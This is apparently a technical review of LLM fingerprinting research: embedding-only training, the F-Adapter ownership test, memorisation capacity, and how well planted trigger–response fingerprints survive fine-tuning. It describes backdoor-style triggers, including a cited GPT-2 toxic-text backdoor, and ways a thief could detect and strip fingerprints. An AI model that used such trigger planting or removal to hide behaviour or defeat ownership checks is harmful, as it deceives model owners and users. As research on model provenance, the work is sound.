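| Modular addition | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

With both ends trained, the random transformers solved every task. For the parentheses task, which has a vocabulary of only four tokens, this meant training 90,112 weights before and after 25.2 million random ones. The trained models also worked in recognisable ways. In the retrieval task, as in fully trained models, attention in the first layer linked each value to its marker, and attention in the second linked the final question to the right value. In modular addition, the embeddings of the numbers formed a circle.

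The column for embeddings alone is the closest to fingerprinting, since LLaMA2's output head stays frozen. Training the input embeddings was enough for three of the four tasks. The exception was modular addition, where the model fitted 68.3% of the training problems but almost none of the test problems, so it had stored answers without learning the rule. It stored about 25,700 answers out of roughly 37,600. Sums have regularities that random pairs lack, but this still suggests that input vectors can hold many answers even when the layers behind them are random.

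Unlike Zhong and Andreas's model, LLaMA2 has no trainable table of positions. This difference could matter, because when they froze that table while training the token embeddings and output head, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 48.5%.

### Pairs that follow no rule

The memorisation task used keys made of two numbers, each with 512 possible values. Zhong and Andreas assigned each of the 262,144 possible keys a random answer between 1 and 512, so each answer contains log₂ 512 = 9 bits of information. They trained a smaller model, with two layers and vectors of 128 numbers, and counted a pair as memorised if the model gave the right answer the highest probability.

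| Training | Weights trained | Pairs memorised | Bits memorised | Bits per trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 659,584 | 80.54% | 1,900,177 | 2.88 |
| Embeddings and output head | 262,784 | 4.53% | 106,876 | 0.41 |

Full training memorised 17.8 times as many pairs with 2.5 times as many trainable weights, so the number of weights explains only part of the gap. With the layers frozen, each trained weight held about a seventh as much information. Longer training would probably not have helped, because accuracy had levelled off in both cases by the end of the 21,000 passes over the data.

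The task was probably especially hard for embeddings because the keys share tokens. Each number appears in 512 keys, so its vector has to help produce 512 unrelated answers, and only the layers can combine it with the vector of the other number in the key. Full training can change how the layers combine the vectors. When the layers are random and frozen, training has to find 1,024 vectors that work together in all 262,144 combinations.

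Zhong and Andreas did not repeat this task with the output head frozen. Freezing the head could hardly improve on 4.53%, since training can leave a trainable head at its initial weights, but it could make the result worse.

Predicting ordinary text falls between the two kinds of task, because a model needs both rules of grammar and many arbitrary facts about words. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trained weights predicted text roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The stories the random transformer wrote were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

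### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas call their explanation for their results subspace selection. A vector of 1,024 numbers can vary in 1,024 independent directions. On their account, training the embeddings confines the vectors inside the model to a small number of these directions, in which the random layers happen to perform the right computation.

One test of this measured how much of the variation in the model's internal vectors lay along the ten directions in which they varied most. For modular addition, the share after the first layer was 63.6% with random layers and 21.5% with full training. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3.3% of the variation in the random model, so it was not simply using a small part of the network.

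This helps explain why some tasks are easy. A two-layer transformer can do modular addition with internal vectors of only six numbers, so the trainer only needs to find a suitable space of a few dimensions. A large random list has no such compact form. Zhong and Andreas also trained embeddings to make one random transformer imitate another, and the error rose sharply as the imitated model's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

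The evidence for subspace selection is weaker on the memorisation task. The ten main directions held 27.5% of the variation in the embeddings when the layers were frozen, compared with 15.0% under full training. But the figures were 27.5% and 25.3% after the first layer, and 24.7% and 23.4% after the second. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain an eighteenfold difference in pairs memorised. Subspace selection is therefore a better explanation of why random layers can do addition than of why they memorise so few pairs.

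### How much a whole model can store

The figure of 0.41 bits per trained weight looks low beside most measurements of whole models, but those measurements were made in very different ways. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random sequences and calculated how much the trained model shortens a compressed copy of the data. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest model that could learn a whole list of random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France". Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used random labels, and Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used random strings of 100 ones and zeros.

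| Measurement | What counted as memorised | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Any saving in the length of the compressed data | About 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Every answer correct | 2.04 to 2.19, for lists of 1,560 facts or more |
| Song and Ye | Any gain in probability over guessing | About 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | At least 90% of a string predicted correctly | About 0.5 to 1 |

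Different definitions of success explain some of the spread, since a model can save a few bits on an answer it still gets wrong. But Song and Ye adapted their definition from Morris and colleagues and got a figure less than a quarter as high, so the data and the training must matter too. Numerical precision has surprisingly little effect. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised Morris and colleagues' measured average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

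The length of training makes a large difference. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. They themselves allowed up to 40,000 exposures. Tuning was just as important. The number of weights needed in the layers grew faster than the number of facts when they adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, but much more slowly than the number of facts when they also tuned the other training settings.

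Comparing 0.41 with another team's figure is therefore unreliable. Comparing it with 2.88 is fairer because the two models had the same architecture, data and learning rate, though that learning rate may have suited one kind of training better than the other.

### Where the memories sit

Embedding-only training freezes the feed-forward networks, which seem to hold most memorised sequences in ordinary transformers. Nguyen and colleagues trained one-layer models on one set of random strings and then on another, until the models had forgotten the first. They restored the old feed-forward weights but kept the new attention weights, and accuracy on the first set rose above chance again without further training. They conclude that attention identifies the sequence for the feed-forward network, which stores what comes next.

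Theory also suggests this. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorise labels for N sequences with only about √N weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the token vectors are well separated and all the other weights can be chosen freely. The analysis suggests that attention can tell sequences apart efficiently, but that the feed-forward network is the bottleneck when each token needs a label. The proof does not show that ordinary training would find such weights, and it does not apply when those weights are frozen.

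Embeddings can still hold a lot of arbitrary information if the layers train with them. The largest list that Basareh and colleagues tested had 49,920 facts. At the width they report, the smallest model that learned it had about 316,000 weights in its embedding table and only 4,617 elsewhere, so the table held 99% of the weights. Zhong and Andreas trained a similar number of embedding weights, but their model learned less than a quarter as many associations.

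The comparison is not quite fair, because each entity was the subject of only three facts, while each number in the other experiment appeared in 512 keys. Basareh and colleagues tested the effect of such sharing with lists of 9,216 facts. Vectors of six numbers were enough when every fact had its own subject, but the vectors needed 45 numbers when 96 subjects each had 96 facts. By their formula, the layers grew from 522 weights to 24,975. Part of this growth made up for a much smaller embedding table, but it also shows that the layers have to do more when many answers depend on the same token, and frozen layers cannot grow or adapt to do so.

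### Limits on a shared prompt

Soft prompting is a closely related method in which the trained vectors are placed before every input. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) constructs just two examples that a one-layer transformer cannot memorise with a soft prompt of any length.

Both examples end in the same token, x₀. The first input is X₁ = [x₁, x₀] and the second is X₂ = [x₂, x₀], and the model should give a different output at x₀ in each case. With a prompt P in front, the attention result at x₀ is

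Att(x₀, [P, Xᵢ]) = λᵢ · Att(x₀, Xᵢ) + μᵢ · Att(x₀, P),

where λᵢ and μᵢ are positive numbers. The first term comes from the original input and the second from the prompt. The vector Att(x₀, P) is the same in both examples, so the prompt can push the two results only in the same direction, though perhaps by different amounts. Wang and colleagues choose the inputs and outputs so that the first example needs this vector to lie in one region and the second needs it to lie in another, and the two regions do not overlap. A longer prompt can produce a different vector, but it is still a single vector for both examples.

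The proof assumes one attention head, full-rank attention matrices and a feed-forward network in which few different inputs lead to the same output. In a test with vectors of ten numbers, lengthening the prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point. A small LoRA update to the feed-forward network brought the error below 10⁻¹⁰.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) extends the one-layer result to several heads with weaker assumptions. It also uses counting arguments to prove two limits for transformers of any depth. The proofs assume that the vectors have a maximum length, that the model can magnify a small difference in its input only by a limited factor, and that answers need to be correct only to a given precision. Nearly identical prompts then lead to nearly identical outputs, so a prompt of fixed length can produce only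 a finite number of distinguishable results. The number of possible lists of answers grows exponentially with the number of pairs and soon exceeds the number of distinguishable results, so the number of arbitrary pairs a prompt can reliably teach grows at most in proportion to its length. The second limit is a ceiling that applies to prompts of any length, because attention averages over the prompt and can distinguish only a limited number of mixtures of vectors.

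These limits depend on the frozen model. Wang and colleagues also prove that a specially built transformer can approximate any sufficiently smooth function, given the right prompt. Such constructions are far from practical. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one would need a prompt of more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to memorise two pairs. The upper limits are also hard to apply, since the magnification factor of a deep language model may be enormous.

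A new control word is much like a soft prompt with one vector, because the same trained vector enters every prompt that uses the word and all the other tokens keep their original embeddings. The limits on soft prompts therefore apply to it fairly directly. For example, one word could make a model answer every question more briefly, but it could hardly teach the model a different random code for each country.

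Fingerprint training can change the embeddings of the key itself. In the two-example proof, this would mean changing x₁ and x₂, so the term Att(x₀, Xᵢ) could change separately for each example and the argument would no longer hold. The keys share some tokens, including those of the final word "FINGERPRINT", and changing their vectors has the same effect as a common prompt. This shared effect suits the publisher, who wants all ten keys to produce the same response.

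### The information in ten fingerprint keys

Xu and colleagues blame "limited learning capacity", which could mean a lack of storage space, but a rough calculation makes that reading doubtful. The figures below are estimates, not experimental findings.

Specifying one of LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits. If the hedgehog response has six tokens, it contains at most 90 bits. All ten keys share it, so the model needs to store it only once. Storing enough about the keys to reject 999 out of 1,000 lookalikes would take roughly 10 more bits per key, or 100 bits for all ten, although the fingerprint success rate doesn't require the model to reject lookalikes.

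The amount is much larger if the model also has to predict the keys, as in the main experiment. Ten keys of 60 random tokens contain up to 10 × 60 × 15 = 9,000 bits. The true figure is probably lower, because some characters repeat and the fragments of a Chinese character partly predict one another.

Suppose all ten keys use the same 60 tokens in different orders. The embedding rows for those tokens hold 245,760 trainable weights. This estimate of the available space is pessimistic, because keys with more distinct tokens would give the trainer more rows.

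| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shared response | 6 × 15 | 90 |
| Ten random keys | 10 × 60 × 15 | 9,000 |
| Space at 0.41 bits per weight | 245,760 × 0.41 | About 100,800 |
| Space at a tenth of that rate | 245,760 × 0.041 | About 10,100 |

At the rate Zhong and Andreas measured, the rows have about 11 times the space needed for the keys and more than 1,000 times that needed for the response. Even a tenth of that rate would be just enough for both.

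The rate may not carry over to LLaMA2, because it comes from a tiny random model whose output head was also trainable, whereas LLaMA2 has layers that already process language. The calculation also doesn't show whether the frozen layers can turn the stored information into the right tokens, or whether training would find vectors that make them do so. But it does make it unlikely that ten pairs failed simply because 60 or more rows ran out of capacity.

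### What else could have gone wrong

The loss is a likely cause, because it trained the model to predict the scrambled keys as well as the response. If only the response were scored, the model would no longer have to learn to predict the keys, and the tokens the keys share would then help, because every key leads to the same answer.

The ordinary training examples may also have interfered. They share some tokens with the keys, and the trainer wants those tokens to keep their usual effect in ordinary text. A vector that helps trigger the hedgehog response may work badly in the other examples. Full fine-tuning can teach the layers to treat a token differently in the two contexts, but embedding-only training has to rely on distinctions the layers already make.

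Training may have been too short. Planting the fingerprint took less than a minute, whereas Zhong and Andreas trained for about 168,000 steps on their memorisation task. Song and Ye found that the time needed rises steeply as the data fill more of a model's capacity. By their formula, data that fill 10% of the capacity need about 37 passes, and data that fill half need about 3,100. The state of the layers also matters. Nguyen and colleagues found that models that had already memorised many random strings learned new ones faster, and their largest one-layer model learned some after seeing them once. Both results come from models whose layers could change, so they don't show how long embedding-only training would need.

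The frozen layers may also have no easy way to get from the key to the response. The model has to produce a Japanese word straight after an English one, and the key's vectors can influence this only through the existing attention and feed-forward weights. The first token is probably the hardest, because once the first characters have appeared, the model's knowledge of Japanese may help it finish the word.

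Fairly small experiments could separate these explanations. A publisher could train a single key for much longer and score only the response. If that failed, the problem would probably lie in what the frozen layers can do with the vectors. If one key worked but ten did not, interference between keys would be more likely, and giving each key its own new tokens should help. Xu and colleagues tried planting a single key, but they report the result only for training with an added adapter.

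## How does a small adapter make up for what the embeddings cannot learn?

The F-Adapter is a small linear map that a publisher trains with the embedding table and then keeps secret. When Xu and colleagues used it, all 11 models learned every fingerprint key, and every key still worked after users trained the models further. The adapter does not let the embeddings represent anything new, at least in a model with a separate output head. It probably helps by making a good solution easier to find and by keeping most of the change in a part the publisher never releases. The released model therefore doesn't give the planted response on its own, and the ownership test checks where an embedding table came from.

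### How the F-Adapter works

The adapter multiplies each token's embedding by two thin matrices, A and B, and adds the result to the embedding. For the whole table E, this gives

E′ = E + EAB.

If each embedding has d numbers, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and d columns. The rank r is much smaller than d.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the adapter has rank 1, with A the column (1, 0) and B the row (0, 0.5). Multiplying a token's embedding (2, 3) by A gives 2, and multiplying that by B gives (0, 1). Adding this to the original embedding gives (2, 4). The same steps change another token's embedding from (4, 3) to (4, 5). The adapter uses the same two matrices to compute the correction for every token, so it doesn't store a separate correction for each one.

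In LLaMA2 7B, an adapter of rank 16 would have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights. This is exactly a thousandth of the 131,072,000 weights in the embedding table, or as many as in 32 of its rows. Xu and colleagues do not give the rank they used and specify only that it is much smaller than d. (The ranks of 8 and 16 in their results belong to a separate test, in which the users trained with LoRA.)

To plant the fingerprint, the publisher freezes the non-embedding weights and trains the embedding table E and the adapter (A and B) together on the secret keys and ordinary examples. It then releases the trained table with the original non-embedding weights, but keeps the keys and the adapter private.

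To test a suspect model, the owner takes its embedding table, Eᵤ, applies the secret adapter and feeds the resulting vectors into the original non-embedding weights. The test succeeds if this combined model gives the planted response y to every key xᵢ:

M(Eᵤ + EᵤAB, original non-embedding weights)(xᵢ) = y.

The suspect's own attention and feed-forward weights play no part in the test.

### What the adapter achieved

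The success rate was 100% for all 51 user models. With the same data, full fine-tuning had averaged 41% on the decoder-only models, and embedding-only training had averaged 43%.

The comparison favours the adapter, because its test restores the original layers and so removes any damage users' training did to them. The other two methods had to work in the user's complete model. Xu and colleagues did not test embedding-only training the same way, by combining the suspect's embedding table with the original layers, so some of the gap may come from the adapter's easier test. But the adapter did help with learning. Before release, when both methods still used the original layers, the models with the adapter gave the right response to every key, while those with embedding-only training had learned the fewest keys.

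Using the original layers also keeps some kinds of training from affecting the test. If a user applies LoRA only to the attention weights, the embedding table doesn't change, so the test must give the same result as before release.

The adapter's benefit depended heavily on the trigger. The table below shows average success rates for the ten decoder-only models after users' training.

| Trigger | Embedding-only training | With the F-Adapter |
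|---|---|---|
| "green idea nose" | 25.4% | 26.6% |
| "FINGERPRINT" alone | 33.0% | 73.0% |
| Scrambled key | 43.2% | 100% |

The middle row needs some caution. If the key is always the same word and the model always picks its most probable token, each user model should score either 0% or 100%, so the average over five should be a multiple of 20%. Individual figures such as 74% don't fit this pattern, and Xu and colleagues don't explain what differed between the attempts.

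They also planted a single pair in LLaMA2 7B, using only six training examples. The scrambled key still worked after users' fine-tuning on each of the five datasets, while "green idea nose" failed every time. "FINGERPRINT" worked after training on NI v2 and Dolly 2 but failed after Alpaca, Alpaca-GPT4 and ShareGPT. All five tests used the same adapter and the same original layers, so only the changes to the embedding table can explain the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore move a few rows far enough to break a short key. A long key probably survives because its effect is spread over many rows.

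Xu and colleagues' slightly different explanation is that users' data contain nearly all the fragments of a key but almost never the whole sequence. Users' training therefore doesn't directly teach the model a different response to the key. But it can still change the individual embedding rows, since a row can change whenever its token appears.

Two other sets of scrambled keys, one with different phrases and one made entirely of random tokens, reached a 100% success rate on LLaMA2 7B. Replacing the secrets with their MD5 hashes, which are strings of digits and the letters a to f, lowered the rate to 92%. With ten keys and five user models, that is four failures in 50 attempts, so at least one user model would fail a test that requires all ten keys to work.

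With the adapter in place, 9.2% of similar keys also produced the planted response, both before release and after users' training. These similar keys included new secrets generated in the same way as the real ones. Ordinary instructions and the two other sets of keys never produced it. Full fine-tuning with the improved recipe had higher rates in its worst cases, but its average over 12 user models was 4.8%, and in eight of them no similar key worked. The adapter's advantage is that users do not have it, and no similar key worked without it.

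### Ordinary performance

Xu and colleagues compared the ten released decoder-only models with the originals on 24 tasks, giving the models zero, one or five worked examples. The table shows average scores before and after fingerprinting.

| Model | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52.51 → 52.50 | 53.95 → 53.90 | 55.58 → 55.58 |
| LLaMA 13B | 54.95 → 54.89 | 58.40 → 58.42 | 59.74 → 59.98 |
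| LLaMA2 7B | 52.73 → 52.73 | 55.60 → 55.60 | 56.84 → 56.84 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 55.05 → 55.05 | 60.07 → 60.07 | 60.82 → 60.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.62 → 56.60 | 61.43 → 61.40 | 62.81 → 62.93 |
| Amber 7B | 48.69 → 48.47 | 49.81 → 49.57 | 51.07 → 51.11 |
| Vicuna 7B | 55.04 → 55.04 | 56.17 → 56.17 | 56.99 → 56.99 |
| RedPajama 7B | 49.24 → 49.24 | 47.73 → 47.73 | 51.45 → 51.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 47.66 → 47.64 | 48.38 → 48.38 | 48.93 → 48.93 |
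| GPT-J 6B | 47.51 → 47.52 | 48.20 → 48.15 | 49.46 → 49.53 |

No average changed by more than 0.24 points. Some individual scores changed more, but mostly on tests with very few questions. Amber's largest drop when tested without worked examples was 3.6 points on a task called CB, which is two of its 56 questions.

For LLaMA2 7B, LLaMA2 13B and Vicuna, all 75 scores per model are the same before and after training, to two decimal places. These include MMLU, a test with about 14,000 questions. Even a slight change to the embedding table would normally change a few borderline answers. Either training hardly changed these three tables, or the evaluation loaded the same weights twice by mistake.

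These scores are for the released models, which lack the adapter. Xu and colleagues do not report how well the models do ordinary tasks with the adapter attached. The publisher does not need them to do well in that case, because the adapter is attached only to check a fingerprint.

### Does the adapter add capacity?

Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to "augmented memorization capacity". In the plainest sense of the word, this cannot be right for a model with a separate output head. The adapted table is

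E + EAB = E(I + AB),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. E(I + AB) has the same number of rows and columns as E, so it is simply another embedding table. Embedding-only training is free to choose any table, including this one. If the keys work with the adapter, they must also work in an ordinary model whose table already contains these adapted vectors.

The adapter is much more restricted than the embedding table. At rank 16, it can shift all 32,000 tokens only within the same 16 dimensions, whereas the table can move each token in any of 4,096. It also adds only 0.1% to the number of trainable weights. The earlier estimate suggested that the rows already had far more capacity than ten fingerprint pairs need, so a little more would hardly matter.

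One likely benefit of the adapter is easier optimisation. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to token i's input vector to the first layer. In embedding-only training with plain gradient descent and a learning rate of η, one step changes that vector by −ηgᵢ. Each token's vector is therefore updated only from that token's own appearances in the training data.

With the adapter, a step that updates B changes the same vector by

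−η Σⱼ (eᵢA · eⱼA) gⱼ,

where eᵢ is the token's embedding and the sum runs over all the tokens in the training examples. The dot product measures how similar tokens i and j look after A has reduced them to r numbers. Each token now also learns from the others, in proportion to this similarity. Such sharing should help with the fingerprint, because all ten keys lead to the same response and many of their tokens can usefully move in a common direction. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps, but the tokens still share A and B.

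Because B is shared, changing it also moves tokens that never appeared in the training examples, so an adapter that fits the keys may disturb ordinary prompts. The publisher avoids this by leaving the adapter out of the release.

This division into a public and a private part is probably the other reason for the good results. Xu and colleagues say that the adapter relieves the "training pressure" on the embedding table, so the released table stays close to the original. Their benchmark scores support this, though the paper does not report the distance between the two tables. Someone who trains only the embeddings has to release every change, including any that harm ordinary performance.

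A publisher could test how much each benefit matters by releasing the merged table E(I + AB). The keys would work in the released model without the adapter, and the owner could check them through an ordinary online interface. If benchmark scores stayed the same, the adapter would mainly have been a better way to train embeddings. If they fell sharply, keeping the adapter secret would have hidden the harm without preventing it. Xu and colleagues do not report this test.

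With tied embeddings, an adapter that acts only on the input adds something that embedding-only training generally cannot represent. It partly separates the table's two roles, because the input embeddings become E(I + AB) while the output scores are still computed with E. A single tied table generally can't match this, since changing it to fit the input would also change the scores. If the developer instead applies the adapter to the shared table in both roles, both use E(I + AB), which tied training could have reached without the adapter.

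Tied embeddings would also complicate the ownership test, because the owner would have to decide whether to score tokens with the original table or the suspect's, and the results could differ.

### What the ownership test shows

Without the adapter, none of the 11 released models or the 51 user models responded to a key. A user therefore can't discover the fingerprint by trying keys, but the released model also doesn't have the planted behaviour on its own. The response appears only when the owner combines the embedding table with the secret adapter and the original layers.

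A positive result is evidence that the suspect's embedding table was derived from the publisher's, but it is not direct evidence about the other weights. The test could flag someone who copied only the table and trained new layers from scratch, and it could miss someone who copied the layers but replaced the table, for example to support another tokenizer.

Xu and colleagues showed that the original, unfingerprinted models do not respond to the keys, but they tested those models without the adapter. They do not report what happens when the owner applies the adapter to the original embedding table, which would be an important control.

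The original table would probably pass often. The benchmark scores suggest that fingerprinting barely changed it, and if the table didn't change at all in some models, the original must pass because it is the same table. The test also still works after training on as many as 219,000 further examples, which probably changes the table more than the 60 examples used to plant the fingerprint did. This evidence is not conclusive, because a small change in exactly the right direction could matter more than a large one elsewhere, and the failures of "FINGERPRINT" show that the table can matter.

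The problem is clearest in the extreme case where the publisher also freezes the embedding table and trains only the adapter's A and B. The released model would then be identical to the original, so fingerprinting could not harm it. But if the adapter learned the keys, the test would succeed on the released model even though the publisher had planted nothing in it.

This may not matter much for a company that never releases its original weights, because anyone with a closely related table must have got it from the released model, whether or not the fingerprint changed that table. It matters much more for a developer who fine-tunes and fingerprints a public model such as LLaMA2. If the original LLaMA2 table passes the developer's test, other people's LLaMA2 descendants probably pass too, and the test can't distinguish them from copies of the developer's model. The owner of a fingerprinted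 LLaMA2 could check this with Vicuna, which descends from the ordinary LLaMA2, by applying the adapter to Vicuna's table and seeing whether the keys work.

An owner who can read the suspect model's embedding table may not need a planted secret. If the output head is separate from the embeddings, a short fine-tuning run in English should leave many rows for other languages identical to the originals, apart from any weight decay. Thousands of matching rows would be strong evidence of copying. The comparison that failed to separate Llemma from unrelated models used average distances over all layers, which can hide such matches.

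A thief who understands the test can also interfere with it, for example by reordering the 4,096 coordinates of every token vector and making the matching change throughout the model. The model's answers stay the same, apart from rounding, but its table no longer fits the original layers, so the test fails. An owner who suspects this could try to restore the order by matching the columns of the two tables.

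The owner needs access to the suspect's weights, which is the greatest practical obstacle. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UTF*, call this requirement unrealistic in many cases because the suspect can withhold the weights. Xu and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning when the weights are unavailable, and suggest that a publisher might use both methods. *EverTracer* also classes the adapter method as needing the suspect's weights. *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* (2025) also stores a fingerprint in an adapter, but merges the adapter into the model.

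Cai and colleagues suggest combining the F-Adapter with under-trained tokens to make it more reliable. This seems promising, because users' training would rarely change the rows the test depends on. But it would not answer the question about the original table, and might make that question harder to answer, because an unchanged row doesn't show which copy it came from.

### False claims of ownership

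A secret adapter also gives a dishonest publisher a chance to claim someone else's model. Suppose Ada releases a fingerprinted model in January and Ben releases an unrelated model in June. Xu and colleagues consider three ways Ada might claim Ben's model.

The simplest option is to apply her existing adapter to Ben's embedding table. Xu and colleagues tried this with an adapter for LLaMA2 and the table of GPT-J, and the model did not give the planted response. This test was easy to pass because the two models were trained separately and split text differently, so LLaMA2's layers could hardly use GPT-J's vectors even without an adapter. A table from a sibling model would have been a much harder test.

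Ada could instead download Ben's model and train a new adapter to make the model respond to her old key. Training might also change her copy of the table, but she could say the difference came from Ben's later fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues accept that this claim is hard to disprove, because the adapter is private and nobody can see when she trained it.

This scenario is also relevant to the missing control. Ben never trained his table on Ada's key, yet Ada's claim can succeed only if that table works with her new adapter. By treating the threat as serious, Xu and colleagues in effect accept that a table may pass without containing the fingerprint.

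In the third scenario, Ben has fine-tuned his model from a public base model. Ada trains an adapter for the base model and then claims every model derived from that base, including Ben's. Her claim is hard to dismiss because one model can legitimately carry several fingerprints. Xu and colleagues planted three in LLaMA2 7B, one after another, and all three still had a success rate of 100% after further training. They compare this to the MIT License, which lets people modify and relicense software as long as they keep the original notice.

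They propose handling the second and third scenarios by having each publisher register its keys and adapter with a trusted third party when it releases a model. Users would ignore claims from anyone who had not registered. Ada's January adapter would not work on Ben's model, and an adapter she trained after June would almost certainly differ from the one she had registered.

Registration also creates risks. If the adapter leaked, a user could search for keys that trigger the response, although Xu and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation. They suggest publishing most of the adapter and keeping the rest secret. They also admit that setting up a fair and transparent third party may be harder than verification. A publisher could reduce the need to trust a third party by publishing a dated cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the keys and adapter. The hash would prove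 that the keys and adapter existed on that date, and the publisher could keep both secret until a dispute arose.

Dates alone do not solve the third scenario. Ada could train an adapter for a public base model and register it before Ben began fine-tuning that model. If the adapter still worked on Ben's table, her registration would be genuine and earlier than his model, but her claim would be false. The registry would also have to check that Ada had released a fingerprinted model and that Ben's model descended from it, which the adapter test may be unable to show.

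False claims are a wider problem in fingerprinting. *FIT-Print* (2025) found that existing methods that leave the model unmodified let an attacker claim other people's models, mainly because they compare two models' outputs with each other rather than with a fixed target. The F-Adapter has a fixed target, the word for hedgehog. But the owner also supplies the adapter that makes an embedding table produce that word, so the target offers little protection unless the owner can prove that the adapter came first.

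## Does the planted behaviour survive later training, and do newer methods do better?

Later training often leaves the planted embedding rows unchanged, but the behaviour can still disappear because the layers that process those rows change. Several fingerprints from 2025 survive later training much better than the first methods did, at least in their inventors' own tests. But the same fingerprint can score 100% in one paper and 0% in another, so rankings based on scores from different papers are unreliable.

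### Why an unchanged row can stop working

Suppose a publisher has planted a response in a model with a separate output head. Let the margin m be the amount by which the score of the planted token exceeds that of its closest rival. A user then trains the model further. If the changes are small, the margin changes by roughly

Δm ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ · Δeᵢ + b · ΔW,

where Δeᵢ is the change in the embedding of the key's i-th token, ΔW is the change in all the non-embedding weights, and aᵢ and b are the gradients of the margin with respect to each. The planted token stays on top as long as m + Δm is above zero.

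The first term is zero if the user applies LoRA only to the attention layers, and close to zero if the user trains all the weights on data that contain none of the key's tokens. It is likely to be larger if the key is made of common fragments, because the data are more likely to contain them. The second term remains in every case and can be large enough to remove the response.

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, showed how much a trigger can depend on the layers. They trained GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers and 355 million weights, to write toxic text after a three-word phrase. A classifier gave the model's output an average toxicity probability of 0.29 with the phrase and 0.03 without it. They then replaced the output of one layer's feed-forward network with its average value, leaving the embeddings unchanged. Doing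 this in the third layer reduced the probability with the phrase to 0.13, but doing it in the fifth had no effect. Fine-tuning changes a layer far less drastically, though it changes many layers at once.

Fingerprints made of rare tokens also show that protecting the rows has limits. Cai and colleagues built both the key and the response from tokens the model had hardly seen in training. Their fingerprint in LLaMA2 7B Chat still worked after training on each of four datasets, the largest with about 200,000 examples. In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later planted this kind of fingerprint in four models. The fingerprints survived every time on LLaMA2 7B, but on Mistral 7B and GPT-J 6B the success rate fell to 0%, even when users trained with LoRA, which normally leaves the embedding table unchanged. Before users' training, the success rate averaged 89.5% across the four models,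 so each must have started at 58% or higher. Both teams had trained all the weights to plant these fingerprints, so users' training may have overwritten the part stored in the layers.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, also found that models forgot the pairs whose responses had a lower probability immediately after planting. The number of pairs lost grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of user training examples. Training on mathematics problems erased fewer pairs than training on general instructions, probably because the problems resembled the keys less. Keys made of random tokens survived better than English sentences when both had random responses, and they suggest this was for the same reason.

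This could put embedding-only training at a disadvantage. If the model learns a response only weakly, small changes in the layers may remove it. Xu and colleagues recorded whether the response appeared but not how probable it was, so their results can't show whether this happens.

### Finding and undoing a change in the table

A thief who has the original weights can subtract the original embedding table from the modified one. If the publisher trained 60 rows of LLaMA2, the difference has 60 non-zero rows and 31,940 rows of zeros. The non-zero rows show which tokens the keys contain, though not their order. Copying the 60 original rows back removes the planted behaviour, because nothing else in the model changed.

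This is worth doing only if the stolen model has something the original lacks. Suppose a company fine-tunes the public LLaMA2 on legal documents and then plants a fingerprint in the embedding table. Fine-tuning has already changed the rows of common tokens, which helps to hide a fingerprint in them, but a changed row for a rare token stands out. Because ordinary text hardly uses rare tokens, a fingerprint in their rows is protected from later training but is also easy to detect, and the thief can restore the original rows with almost no loss of performance.

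If the key consists of common fragments, the thief can restore the whole original LLaMA2 embedding table and keep the company's layers. This removes the fingerprint along with everything the table learned from the legal documents. The loss is probably modest, because most of what the model learned should be in the layers, but the thief would have to test the model to find out.

A company can prevent this comparison by never releasing an unfingerprinted relative of its model. A thief could still use Land and Bartolo's method, which doesn't need the original weights, to find all the under-trained tokens and overwrite their rows. This would erase a fingerprint that depends on such tokens, but not one that uses common fragments.

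A fingerprint planted by full fine-tuning is harder to separate from the rest of a model, because planting it changes the same weights as the model's other training. Someone who has the version from just before planting can still isolate it. *Fingerprint Vector* subtracts a clean model's weights from those of its fingerprinted copy and adds the difference to other models with the same ancestor. With scrambled keys planted in LLaMA2 7B, the transferred fingerprint had a success rate of 100% in Vicuna, 87.5% in WizardMath and 62.5% in Tulu. This suggests that the difference in weights contains most of a fingerprint, though the experiment did not test removing one.

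The same subtraction can help a fingerprint survive. In *From Evaluation to Defense*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) use it to find the directions in which planting changed each weight matrix, then add a penalty to later training for moving the weights along those directions. They report success rates at least 10 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Whoever does the later training has to apply the penalty, so the method may help a company that fine-tunes its own fingerprinted model, but it doesn't protect the fingerprint from a thief's fine-tuning.

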